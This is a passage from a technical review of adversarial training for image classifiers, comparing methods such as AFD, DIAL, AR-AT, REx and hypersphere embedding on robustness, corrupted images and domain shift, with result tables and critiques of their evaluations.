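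For images, though, the second term is enormous. In CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and D can be nearly as large, so a budget of 8/255 gives an exponent of about six million. The bound is informative only if it is below M, which would require the number of training images to be millions of digits long. The theorem gives a reason to expect some benefit from robustness, but no usable estimate of how large that benefit is.

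The shifts it covers are also small. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale changes a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5, eleven times the usual adversarial training limit of 0.5. Yi and colleagues exclude ImageNet-R, a dataset of cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, because most of its pixels differ too much from those of photographs. A new background would also change the pixels too much.

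Another of their theorems limits the average squared distance between paired images, so a few images may change a lot, but it requires the network to withstand changes of up to 2r/κ around each training image. With r = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, that is an ℓ2 distance of 10, twenty times the usual budget. As κ approaches zero, the network's output has to become almost constant.

Yi and colleagues also prove that, during adversarial training, the gap between the robust loss and its lowest possible value shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of training steps. The proof assumes that the loss has a single peak within the budget around each image. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks on real networks ended at many different points, which does not fit this assumption.

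### Small budgets and corrupted images

Yi and colleagues tested their prediction with ResNet-34 networks. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and ℓ2 budgets of about 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10-C figures are for the highest severity level, and the ImageNet-C figures are averages over all five levels.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
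| Ordinary | 94.8% | 57.8% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 94.9% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.5% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 33.4% |

On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training raised accuracy on shifted data by 13 points without reducing clean accuracy. The gain came mainly from noise and blur, while accuracy in fog fell from 67.0% to 51.1%. The theorem cannot explain the gain, because corruptions this severe far exceed the perturbation budgets used in training.

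The ImageNet gain is probably exaggerated. An ordinary ResNet-50 usually averages about 39% on ImageNet-C, so 15% is very low even for a somewhat smaller network. In these tests, brightening the images alone reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 74.0% to 33.7%.

The group also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, with adversarial changes to the numbers that represent words inside the model. In one task, the model was trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Using ℓ∞ perturbations left its accuracy on such conversations at about 83%, but raised its accuracy on letters from 82.5% to 84.1% and on face-to-face conversations from 81.6% to 83.6%. Accuracy also rose under most of the other shifts in the study, although it fell slightly when a model trained to compare video captions was tested on image captions.

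### Adversarial data augmentation

Pixel distance is a poor measure of many natural shifts. Colouring a grey digit changes many pixel values by a lot, but it is still the same digit. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, therefore measured distance between the network's features instead. Starting from an image x₀ with label y, they searched for an image x that maximises

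$$L(\theta, x, y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|h(x)-h(x_0)\big\|_2^2$$

where h is the feature extractor. The penalty weight γ takes the place of a fixed budget, and a smaller γ permits larger changes. The method works as follows:

1. Train the network for a number of steps, 100 in the experiments with digits.
2. Draw images from the dataset and change each with gradient steps that increase the expression above.
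3. Add the changed images to the dataset with their original labels.
4. Repeat this K times, then continue training on the enlarged dataset.

Unlike in standard adversarial training, the adversarial examples stay in the dataset beside the originals, so by the end of training many of them target an earlier version of the network.

Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other digit datasets. With γ = 1 and four rounds, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 33.5% on SVHN, from 54.8% to 58.4% on MNIST-M, which has coloured backgrounds, and from 40.6% to 44.1% on a set of synthetic digits. On USPS, whose digits look much like MNIST's, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.8%. They attribute the drop to a trade-off between performance on distant and nearby data.

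They also trained networks to label every pixel in computer-generated street scenes, and scored them by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The score rose from 11.7% to 20.5%, averaged over five weather and lighting conditions, for a network trained on a highway at night and tested in a city resembling New York. It fell from 15.8% to 13.5% for one trained on that city in spring and tested on the highway. It rose for most of the other combinations.

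Later comparisons were less favourable. Xin and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, each with several training domains (sets of images with a common origin or style, such as sketches). It scored 1.3 to 2.6 points below ordinary training on all four. Another group tested it on NICO, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings, where it scored 66.6%, compared with 73.2% for ordinary training, but the group used fewer gradient steps per image than the original work. Both groups were proposing competing methods, and Volpi and colleagues had designed their method for a single training domain.

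### Perturbations shared across a domain

When training data come from several domains, a learner can look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does so by seeking features for which one last layer is optimal in every training domain. Xin and colleagues relate this to their own method, in which all the images of a domain receive the same perturbation. For a small budget ε, adversarial training approximately adds one of these penalties to the ordinary loss:

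$$\text{one perturbation per image:}\quad \varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x L\big\| \qquad\qquad \text{one per domain:}\quad \varepsilon\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x L\,\big\|$$

If brightening a pixel raises the loss on half the images and lowers it equally on the other half, the per-image penalty is positive, but the gradients cancel in the per-domain penalty. A shared perturbation therefore mainly affects what a domain's images have in common.

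The usual form of IRM also penalises an average gradient, but it weights each image's gradient by the image itself. Xin and colleagues show that the two penalties match, up to a constant factor and the network's bias terms, when every domain contains a single image and the perturbation is a multiple of that image, which only makes the image brighter or darker. For real domains, the formulas are only similar, and this does not prove that shared perturbations lead to stable features.

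The gains on realistic images were small. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.0% on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The changes on NICO and on wildlife photographs from different locations were within the variation between runs.

The largest gain in accuracy, from 58.5% to 68.4%, was on Coloured MNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its label in training but can predict the wrong label in the test domain. However, the group used data from the test domain to choose the training settings. When they chose the settings using only the training domains, accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary training. In the hardest test domain, both networks were right only about 10% of the time, which suggests they relied almost entirely on colour.

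Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed two more elaborate versions in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*. They reasoned that backgrounds and styles contain repeated patterns, such as grass or snow, and that the perturbations should have a similarly simple structure. MAT learns 5 to 20 perturbations for each domain and adds one weighted mixture of them to every image in that domain. LDAT learns a single perturbation as the product of two thin matrices, which limits the number of independent patterns in it.

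| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial, per image | MAT | LDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 62.1% | 62.1% | 64.5% | 61.0% |
| VLCS (photographs from four datasets) | 74.4% | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| NICO | 73.2% | 69.7% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Coloured MNIST | 28.1% | 29.1% | 65.4% | 52.5% |

Without Coloured MNIST, the average accuracies are 72.9% for ordinary training, 72.7% for per-image adversarial training, 73.9% for MAT and 73.3% for LDAT. MAT's one-point advantage over ordinary training comes largely from OfficeHome, where its accuracy varied by about two points between runs. On Coloured MNIST, Wang and colleagues also used data from the test domain to choose settings. MAT's accuracy there fell to 34.9% when they used 200 perturbations.

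Per-image adversarial training lowered accuracy on NICO in both groups' tests. Separate ℓ2 perturbations also did not consistently help on shifted data in the linear models that Wang, Pan and Wang analysed in 2026.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem for a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. In ordinary training, a lower bound on the classifier's relative reliance on the spurious feature grows as that feature becomes more strongly correlated with the label. With shared perturbations, under a certain condition, the bound no longer grows steadily. But a lower bound does not cap reliance, so the theorem does not show that reliance falls. By the paper's formulas, the condition requires a perturbation at least 80% as large as the spurious feature.

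### Separate normalisation for attacked images

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie et al., 2020) introduced AdvProp, a training method designed to avoid the loss of clean accuracy. It changes how a network handles batch normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales each feature using its mean and spread over the current batch of images. These statistics can differ between clean and attacked images. If a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, an evenly mixed batch has a mean of 1, which is wrong for both.

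AdvProp keeps two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shares all other weights. The network trains on both kinds of image but uses only the clean set of layers after training. With EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, this raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. It also lowered mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, measured relative to AlexNet's errors, from 59.4% to 52.9%. Accuracy rose by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ordinary networks tend to get wrong, and by 4.8 points on Stylized-ImageNet, which gives photographs the textures of paintings.

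These gains on realistic images are larger than those from shared perturbations, and clean accuracy also rose. Shifted accuracy improved much more than clean accuracy, so the gains probably don't come only from a generally better classifier. The result suggests that part of the accuracy usually lost in adversarial training is lost because clean and adversarial inputs share the same normalisation.

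### Perturbations from a generative model

Altering the settings of an image generator can also produce larger but realistic changes. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, used StyleGAN, which builds an image from style variables and noise variables. In a bedroom scene, the style variables control features such as the viewpoint, furniture and colours, while the noise variables affect only fine details.

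The attack adjusts these variables in small steps towards the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, and usually succeeds within two to ten steps. It does not limit how much any pixel can change. The classifier then trains on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Poursaeed and colleagues altered different layers of the generator separately to make the examples more varied, producing both coarse and fine changes.

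Poursaeed and colleagues report higher accuracy on both clean and out-of-domain images in tests on scenes and faces. Stutz and colleagues likewise found that training on examples near the data manifold can raise clean accuracy. The approach of Poursaeed and colleagues needs a generator that covers the images of interest, and the generator's changes must preserve the label. They argue that limiting the number of steps makes even coarse changes safe.

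### Transfer to new tasks

Robust networks may also learn features that are more useful for other tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman and colleagues (2020) adapted ImageNet networks, some adversarially trained and some not, to twelve other image classification datasets. They froze the feature extractor and trained only a new last layer in one set of experiments, and fine-tuned the whole network in another. The robust networks were often more accurate on the new task, although they were less accurate on ImageNet.

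Among networks with the same robustness, those with higher clean accuracy on ImageNet tended to transfer better. The best training budget differed between datasets, so more robustness did not always help.

Transfer is a different test from accuracy on shifted data, because the network receives labelled examples from the new dataset. A robust extractor might give a linear layer better features even if the original classifier fails when its test images change.

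Yi and colleagues combined the two tests by training networks on ImageNet, fine-tuning them on CIFAR-10 and testing them on CIFAR-10-C. With ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy on the corrupted images was 69.7% after ordinary pretraining and 70.6% or 70.7% after adversarial pretraining. Clean accuracy hardly differed, at 94.7% after ordinary, 95.1% after ℓ2 and 94.3% after ℓ∞ pretraining. Adversarial fine-tuning had a larger effect. Even after ordinary pretraining, ℓ∞ fine-tuning raised accuracy on the corrupted images to 73.9%, but it lowered clean accuracy to 92.1%.

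They also give a theoretical reason for the benefit of robust pretraining. If a pretrained network has a worst-case loss of at most κ near its pretraining distribution Q₀, its worst-case loss near the new distribution P₀ is at most

$$\kappa + 2M\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, Q_0)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The distributions of enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures and ImageNet photographs overlap very little, so the limit is close to 2M, twice the largest possible loss, and gives no information about the experiment.

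### Whether the resulting networks withstand attacks

Most of this work does not test the networks against attacks. Volpi, Yi, Xin, Wang and their colleagues report no robust accuracy for the methods described here. The main results for AdvProp and for transfer learning are also accuracies on unattacked images. Poursaeed and colleagues, however, tested recolouring, spatial distortion, and both perceptual and additive perturbations, none of which they had used in training, and report better robustness than earlier defences.

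The other networks might not do well under AutoAttack, because their perturbation budgets were small. The ℓ∞ budget that Yi and colleagues used is a quarter of the standard one for CIFAR-10 and half the standard one for ImageNet. Wang and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 on most datasets, whereas the robust ImageNet networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested had budgets from 0.25 to 5.

Sharing one perturbation across images weakens the training attack further, because an ordinary attacker can usually do more damage by choosing a separate perturbation for each image. At test time, AdvProp drops the normalisation layers that handled attacked images in training. Fine-tuning a robust network with ordinary training changes its features and may remove their robustness.

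Stronger perturbations also reduced the benefit on shifted data. When Yi and colleagues increased the perturbation budget used in training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the loss of clean accuracy at larger budgets. On NICO, Xin and colleagues reached 72.6% accuracy with ℓ2 budgets between 0.01 and 0.1, but no more than 67.9% with budgets between 1 and 10. Wang and colleagues found that per-image adversarial training lost much of its accuracy on NICO as the perturbations grew, while training with perturbations shared across a domain lost less. The budgets that work best for accuracy on shifted data may therefore be too small to give much protection against a standard attack.

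## Adversarial feature desensitisation

In domain adaptation, a classifier learns from labelled data in one distribution, the source domain, and must work in another, the target domain, for which it usually has only unlabelled data. A common approach is to learn features that have the same distribution in both domains. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to attacks in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*. Their method, adversarial feature desensitisation (AFD), treats clean images as the source domain and attacked images as the target domain. It trains the network to learn features that identify an image's class but do not reveal whether the image is clean or attacked.

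### The bound on adversarial error

AFD rests on a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published for domain adaptation in 2010. Let C be the last layer of the network, and let Z and Z′ be the distributions of the features of clean and attacked images. Then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(C) \;\le\; R_{\text{clean}}(C) + \tfrac12\, d(Z, Z') + c$$

where R_clean and R_adv are the shares of clean and attacked images that the network gets wrong. The divergence d is defined through a fixed family 𝓗 of classifiers:

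$$d(Z,Z') = 2 \sup_{C_1, C_2 \in \mathcal{H}} \Big| P_{z\sim Z}\big[C_1(z)\neq C_2(z)\big] - P_{z\sim Z'}\big[C_1(z)\neq C_2(z)\big] \Big|$$

Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the clean features and some share of the attacked ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs.

Searching all pairs is impractical, so AFD estimates the divergence with a discriminator, a small network that uses the features to classify images as clean or attacked. If it correctly classifies a fraction a of the clean images and a fraction b of the attacked ones, the estimate is 2|a + b − 1|. Accuracy of 50% on both kinds gives an estimate of zero. Accuracy of 60% on both adds 20 percentage points to the bound, and 90% adds 80.

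Bashivan and colleagues argue that this gives AFD an advantage over adversarial training. The attack used in adversarial training may not find the worst permitted change, so that method minimises only a lower bound on the true adversarial error. AFD minimises an upper bound, so they expect it to hold up better against stronger or unfamiliar attacks. But AFD ignores c and estimates the divergence from the same kind of imperfect attack, using a discriminator that may fail to detect some differences. The quantity it minimises in practice may therefore be well below the error under a stronger attack.

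### What the constant hides

The constant c is the lowest total error, on clean and attacked images together, that any last layer in the family could achieve with the given features. It doesn't depend on which last layer is chosen, but training also changes the features, which can change c, although *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that researchers often disregard it.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show with a simple example how much this can matter. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is right on every input in both domains. Suppose the feature is x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs. Both domains then cover the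 interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no discriminator can separate them. But a feature above ½ means label 1 in the source domain and label 0 in the target domain. For any last layer, the error rates in the two domains therefore add up to 100%, and c has risen from 0 to 1.

The equivalent for images would be an extractor that gives attacked cats the features of clean dogs, and attacked dogs the features of clean cats. AFD guards against this by giving the discriminator each image's correct label, so that it compares attacked cats only with clean cats. Ordinary domain adaptation cannot do this because it lacks labels for the target domain. If the clean and attacked distributions match exactly within every class, any last layer has the same error rate on both kinds of image. Zhao and colleagues also prove that matching features must cause errors when the classes have different frequencies in the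 two domains, but that result does not apply here because an attack leaves the true labels unchanged.

An extractor can match clean and adversarial features by discarding useful information. In the extreme case, it gives every image the same features, which reduces the divergence to zero but leaves the classifier unable to tell classes apart. If fragile features carry information that robust ones lack, as Tsipras and colleagues argue, a perfect match must remove that information and so raise clean error. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that AFD can avoid a trade-off that comes from the data.

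### One training iteration

For each batch of images, AFD goes through these steps:

1. Attack every image with PGD, using the current network.
2. Update the extractor and the last layer to lower the cross-entropy loss on the clean images.
3. Update the discriminator to give high scores to the features of clean images and low scores to those of attacked ones.
4. Update the extractor again so that the discriminator gives the attacked images high scores.

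With D for the discriminator's score, h for the extractor, x′ for the attacked version of x, and m for the number of images in the batch, the losses in steps 3 and 4 are

$$L_D = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \Big[ S\big(-D(h(x_i),y_i)\big) + S\big(D(h(x'_i),y_i)\big) \Big], \qquad L_F = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m S\big(-D(h(x'_i),y_i)\big)$$

where S(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ). An attacked image with a score of −3 contributes about 3.05 to the extractor's loss, and one with a score of +3 contributes only 0.05. A second version of AFD borrows its losses from the Wasserstein GAN, a type of image generator, and uses the raw scores without S. Bashivan and colleagues suggest that its gradients remain useful even when the discriminator becomes very accurate.

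Unlike adversarial training and TRADES, AFD trains the last layer only on clean images. AFD compares whole distributions of features, whereas TRADES compares the predictions for each image before and after the attack. On MNIST, replacing the discriminator with a penalty on the distance between each image's clean and attacked features gave a robust accuracy of only about 80%, and the protection carried over poorly to other attacks. A three-layer discriminator gave 90.7% under PGD when trained without class labels and 97.0% when trained with them.

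An epoch of AFD took 31% longer than one of adversarial training and 4% longer than one of TRADES. Generating attacks takes up most of the training time in all three methods.

### Opposite rankings under PGD and AutoAttack

The group trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
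|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.89% | 0.55% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.92% | 40.07% | 36.14% |
| TRADES | 81.94% | 53.3% | 43.48% |
| AFD, first version | 86.82% | 44.35% | 34.46% |
| AFD, Wasserstein version | 85.95% | 59.38% | 37.33% |

The Wasserstein version is six points more robust than TRADES under PGD but six points less robust under AutoAttack. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for more than a third of the images on which PGD had failed against this version. It lowered accuracy by 22 points more than PGD did for this version of AFD, compared with 10 for TRADES and 4 for adversarial training. Such a large gap suggests gradient masking, so the PGD figure is weak evidence of the network's robustness. Bashivan and colleagues published their code and trained networks, so other researchers could check which of AutoAttack's four attacks found the additional examples.

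The same problem affects the tests on unfamiliar and stronger attacks. The group ran nine attacks, each at several budgets, and averaged the accuracy across budgets. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein version was best or tied for best under eight of the attacks, all gradient-based. Under ℓ∞ PGD with budgets from 0 to 32/255, it averaged 56%, compared with 32% for TRADES and 28% for adversarial training. Given its 59% accuracy at 8/255, this average implies that PGD still failed on about half of the images at budgets between 8/255 and 32/255. When an attack keeps failing at such large budgets, that is another sign of gradient masking. Under AutoAttack, the ninth attack, the averages were 24% for AFD, 25% for TRADES and 22% for adversarial training.

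Bashivan and colleagues also found that the discriminator's estimate of the divergence closely tracked the gap between clean and adversarial error, even for attacks and budgets not used in training. This agrees with the bound, but the gradient-based attacks probably understate the adversarial error.

### Clean accuracy at equal robustness

On CIFAR-10, AFD has the same clean accuracy as adversarial training and is 1.2 points more robust under AutoAttack. The researchers did not repeat many of their experiments, so this difference may be due to chance. The results on two harder datasets are mixed. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the researchers shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels and used a perturbation budget of about 4/255. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

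| Dataset | Adversarial training | TRADES | AFD, Wasserstein version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 56.5% / 18.3% | 60.3% / 21.1% | 58.9% / 18.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43.8% / 9.5% | 37.7% / 12.6% | 47.7% / 9.5% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, AFD has 3.9 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training at the same robust accuracy. This is its best result, though ordinary training still reaches 58.3% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, TRADES beats AFD on both measures.

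The baselines were also weak. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and measured 83.8% clean accuracy and 42.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with this baseline, AFD mostly gives up robustness for clean accuracy, losing five points of robust accuracy and gaining about two points of clean accuracy.

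AFD's features have unusually few dimensions on CIFAR-10. The paper's text reports that 9 principal components explain 99% of their variance, while an appendix table gives 12. Features from adversarial training needed 75, and those from ordinary training needed 70. On CIFAR-100, the two figures for AFD are 76 and 304, compared with 440 for adversarial training. Nine dimensions are enough to keep ten classes equally far apart, so the CIFAR-10 features may contain little information beyond the class, which could make them less useful for a new task.

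### Related methods that align clean and attacked features

Similar methods preceded AFD. ATDA, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises differences between the feature statistics of clean and attacked images. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which appeared a month before AFD, trains an extractor against a discriminator, as AFD does.

A closely related method keeps a loss on attacked images as well. Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, call it DIAL and minimise

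$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda L_{\text{attacked}} - r\, L_{\text{domain}}$$

where L_domain is the discriminator's loss. The minus sign applies only to the extractor, which learns to make the discriminator fail while the discriminator learns to succeed. For L_attacked, the group used either cross-entropy on the correct labels or the penalty from TRADES. They trained a wide network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10:

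| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.3% | 51.5% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.6% | 53.1% |
| DIAL with cross-entropy | 89.6% | 54.3% | 49.9% |
| DIAL with the TRADES penalty | 85.3% | 58.4% | 53.8% |

ATDA reached only 76.9% clean accuracy and 40.1% under AutoAttack in the same tests. For both versions of DIAL, accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack differs by less than five points, as it does for adversarial training. So a discriminator does not necessarily cause the large gap seen in AFD. Training the last layer on attacked images may prevent it.

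With cross-entropy, DIAL's clean accuracy was 4.5 points higher than that of adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was 1.7 points lower. Removing the discriminator lowered clean accuracy by only 1.8 points, so most of the gain probably comes from including clean images in the loss. With the TRADES penalty, DIAL was slightly better than TRADES on both measures. On SVHN, its clean accuracy was 0.3 points higher than that of TRADES, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.5 points higher.

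Waseda and colleagues examined why matching the features of clean and attacked images can harm classification. They first trained a network on both kinds of image, with a penalty on the distance between the features of each clean image and those of its attacked version. For more than 40% of the network's parameters, the gradients of the penalty and of the classification loss pointed in opposing directions. The penalty can reduce the distance by moving the attacked features towards the clean ones, which helps, or by moving the clean features towards the attacked ones, which can corrupt them. The group found that moving the clean features caused most of the conflict, so they treated those features as fixed targets.

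On CIFAR-10, this change helped ResNet-18 only when combined with separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images, as in AdvProp. Together, the two changes raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 85.5% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.5% to 49.3%. The full method, AR-AT, reached 87.8% and 49.0%, compared with 81.3% and 48.5% for TRADES. AR-AT also beat AFD's published result on both measures, but its clean accuracy is still below the roughly 95% that ordinary training of this architecture usually gives.

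AR-AT was both more accurate and more robust than the simple penalty, even though its clean and attacked features were less similar. The average cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.945 with AR-AT and 0.9985 with the simple penalty.

At test time, AR-AT uses the normalisation layers trained on attacked images. Switching to the layers trained on clean images raised clean accuracy to 92.8% but reduced robust accuracy under PGD from 52.1% to 2.0%. AdvProp's networks, which keep only the layers trained on clean images, may have a similar weakness.

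*Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) takes almost the opposite approach. It separates the features that clean and attacked images share from those that differ, and uses the differing features to detect attacks. Clean and attacked images can then go to different classifiers, and the paper reports almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. The result therefore depends on the detector, which an attacker who knows about it could also try to fool. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) also bases a defence on differences between the clean and attacked distributions, and tests it with AutoAttack and a form of PGD that accounts for randomness in the defence.

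### Treating each attack as a domain

AFD has two domains, clean and attacked. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) treat each type of attack as a separate domain. Their approach comes from domain generalisation, in which a network learns from several domains and must then work in others it has no data for. Three of them had worked on AFD, but the group did not include it in their comparisons.

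They first checked whether attacks really produce different distributions. A network that saw only the changes made to CIFAR-10 images identified which of nine attacks had produced them 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For training, they used risk extrapolation (REx), which adds the variance of the losses to their average:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a=1}^{k} L_a + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_k)$$

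Here L_a is the average loss under attack a. Losses of 0.5 and 1.5 have the same average as losses of 1 and 1, but only the first pair incurs a penalty, which is 2.5 with the group's usual β of 10. Training therefore strongly favours improving the network's performance on the attacks that currently harm it most.

The group added REx to two existing methods. One trains on clean images and on ℓ∞ PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attacks, the last of which searches for small ℓ2 changes but has no fixed budget. The other, MSD, trains on a single attack that takes the most harmful of an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ step at each stage. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last two rows, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the set.

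| Test | ℓ∞ PGD only | Three attacks | Three attacks + REx | MSD | MSD + REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.8% | 80.0% | 76.8% | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 44.8% | 33.5% | 43.1% | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| C&W | 17.4% | 14.5% | 29.6% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| All attacks | 16.9% | 14.2% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 19.6% |
| Attacks that no network trained on | 28.9% | 16.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% | 30.3% |

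The main result, a rise in accuracy from 16.9% to 23.5% against all attacks, comes largely from C&W, which the best network was trained on and the ℓ∞ network was not. Against the attacks that were new to every network, ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training did slightly better than training on three attacks with REx, and only MSD with REx beat it. REx did help against two attacks of a very different kind. Compared with ℓ∞ training, training on three attacks with REx raised accuracy from 50.5% to 63.5% when the attacker recoloured images, and from 12.1% to 31.8% when the attacker distorted their shapes.

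This broader protection lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points when the group added REx to the three attacks, and by 1.2 points with MSD. On MNIST, adding REx to the three attacks raised accuracy against all attacks from 3.4% to 25.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 90.0%.

*Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also trains on a pool of attacks. At each iteration, it treats some as known and others as unknown, and keeps the parameters that respond similarly to both.

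### Accuracy on naturally shifted data

Bashivan and colleagues report no tests on natural shifts or common corruptions in the main text or appendix. Their theory gives little reason to expect a benefit on new backgrounds. A feature that detects the water behind a bird has nearly the same distribution for clean and attacked images, so training against the discriminator does not suppress it. Reliance on backgrounds could even increase, as Moayeri and colleagues found for ℓ2 adversarial training.

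The related methods provide some evidence on corruptions. Levi and colleagues tested 18 types of corruption on CIFAR-10, and average accuracy was 81.2% for DIAL and 76.8% for adversarial training. This 4.4-point gap is almost the same as the gap in clean accuracy between DIAL's cross-entropy version and adversarial training. Both networks lost about eight points to the corruptions, so DIAL's advantage seems to come from better classification in general.

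In tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, REx raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 26.5% to 48.2% for training on three attacks and from 42.1% to 51.2% for MSD, but lowered clean accuracy both times. Standard ℓ∞ adversarial training still did best, at 52.3%. The absolute figures look doubtful because the ordinary network averaged only 21.8%, and only 31.7% on images that were merely brighter, whereas an ordinary network tested by Yi and colleagues averaged 57.8% even at the highest severity.

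Both groups also froze the feature extractors they had trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a new last layer for CIFAR-100. DIAL reached 28.6% accuracy, compared with 27.0% for adversarial training and 25.4% for TRADES. REx raised the three-attack network's accuracy from 25.9% to 27.7% but lowered the MSD network's from 28.4% to 27.7%. The ℓ∞ network reached 29.3%, slightly above an ordinary network's 28.9%.

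Domain adaptation can also make a network robust to attacks while it adapts to a natural shift. *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) uses the VisDA-2017 dataset, in which a network learns from labelled computer-generated images and unlabelled photographs, then classifies the photographs. The method trains the network's features to resemble those of a robust pretrained network, without generating attacks during this training. The paper reports that robust accuracy rose from 0% to 43.49% while clean accuracy stayed the same. Unlike domain generalisation, the method needs images from the new distribution during training.

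## Hypersphere embedding

Hypersphere embedding changes only the last layer and the loss, whereas adversarial feature desensitisation needs a second network to compare clean and attacked features. Pang, Yang and colleagues took the technique from face recognition and added it to several forms of adversarial training in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020). They reported large gains in robust accuracy with little loss of clean accuracy and almost no extra computing time, but most of those gains disappear under stronger attacks.

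### Classification by angle

Apart from a constant, an ordinary network's score for class k is the product of the features h(x) and that class's weights w_k, which equals

$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|h(x)\|\cos\theta_k$$

where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. A class can get a high score because its weights point the same way as the features, or just because its weights are long. Hypersphere embedding drops the constant and divides both vectors by their lengths, which puts them on a sphere of radius 1. The score is then cos θ_k, and the network predicts the class whose weights make the smallest angle with the features.

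The training loss for an image of class y is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{k\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

The scale s compensates for the narrow range of the cosine. With ten classes and no scaling, softmax could not give the correct class a probability above 45%, even if its cosine were 1 and all the others were −1. The margin m, which applies only during training, lowers the correct class's score.

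Suppose there are two classes, s is 15 and m is 0.2, and the cosines are 0.6 for the true class and 0.5 for the other. Without the margin, the scaled scores are 9 and 7.5 and the loss is about 0.20. The margin lowers the first score to 6, so the loss rises to 1.70, even though the network still classifies the image correctly. To bring the loss back to 0.20, training would have to raise the true class's cosine to 0.8.

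The scale and margin both affect the balance between clean and robust accuracy. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, raising the margin from 0 to 0.2 improved clean accuracy from 82.5% to 84.9% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 60.4% to 62.0%. A margin of 0.5 reduced them to 74.7% and 56.3%. A scale of 1 instead of 15 gave 89.3% clean accuracy but only 50.3% under PGD.

### Why normalisation should help

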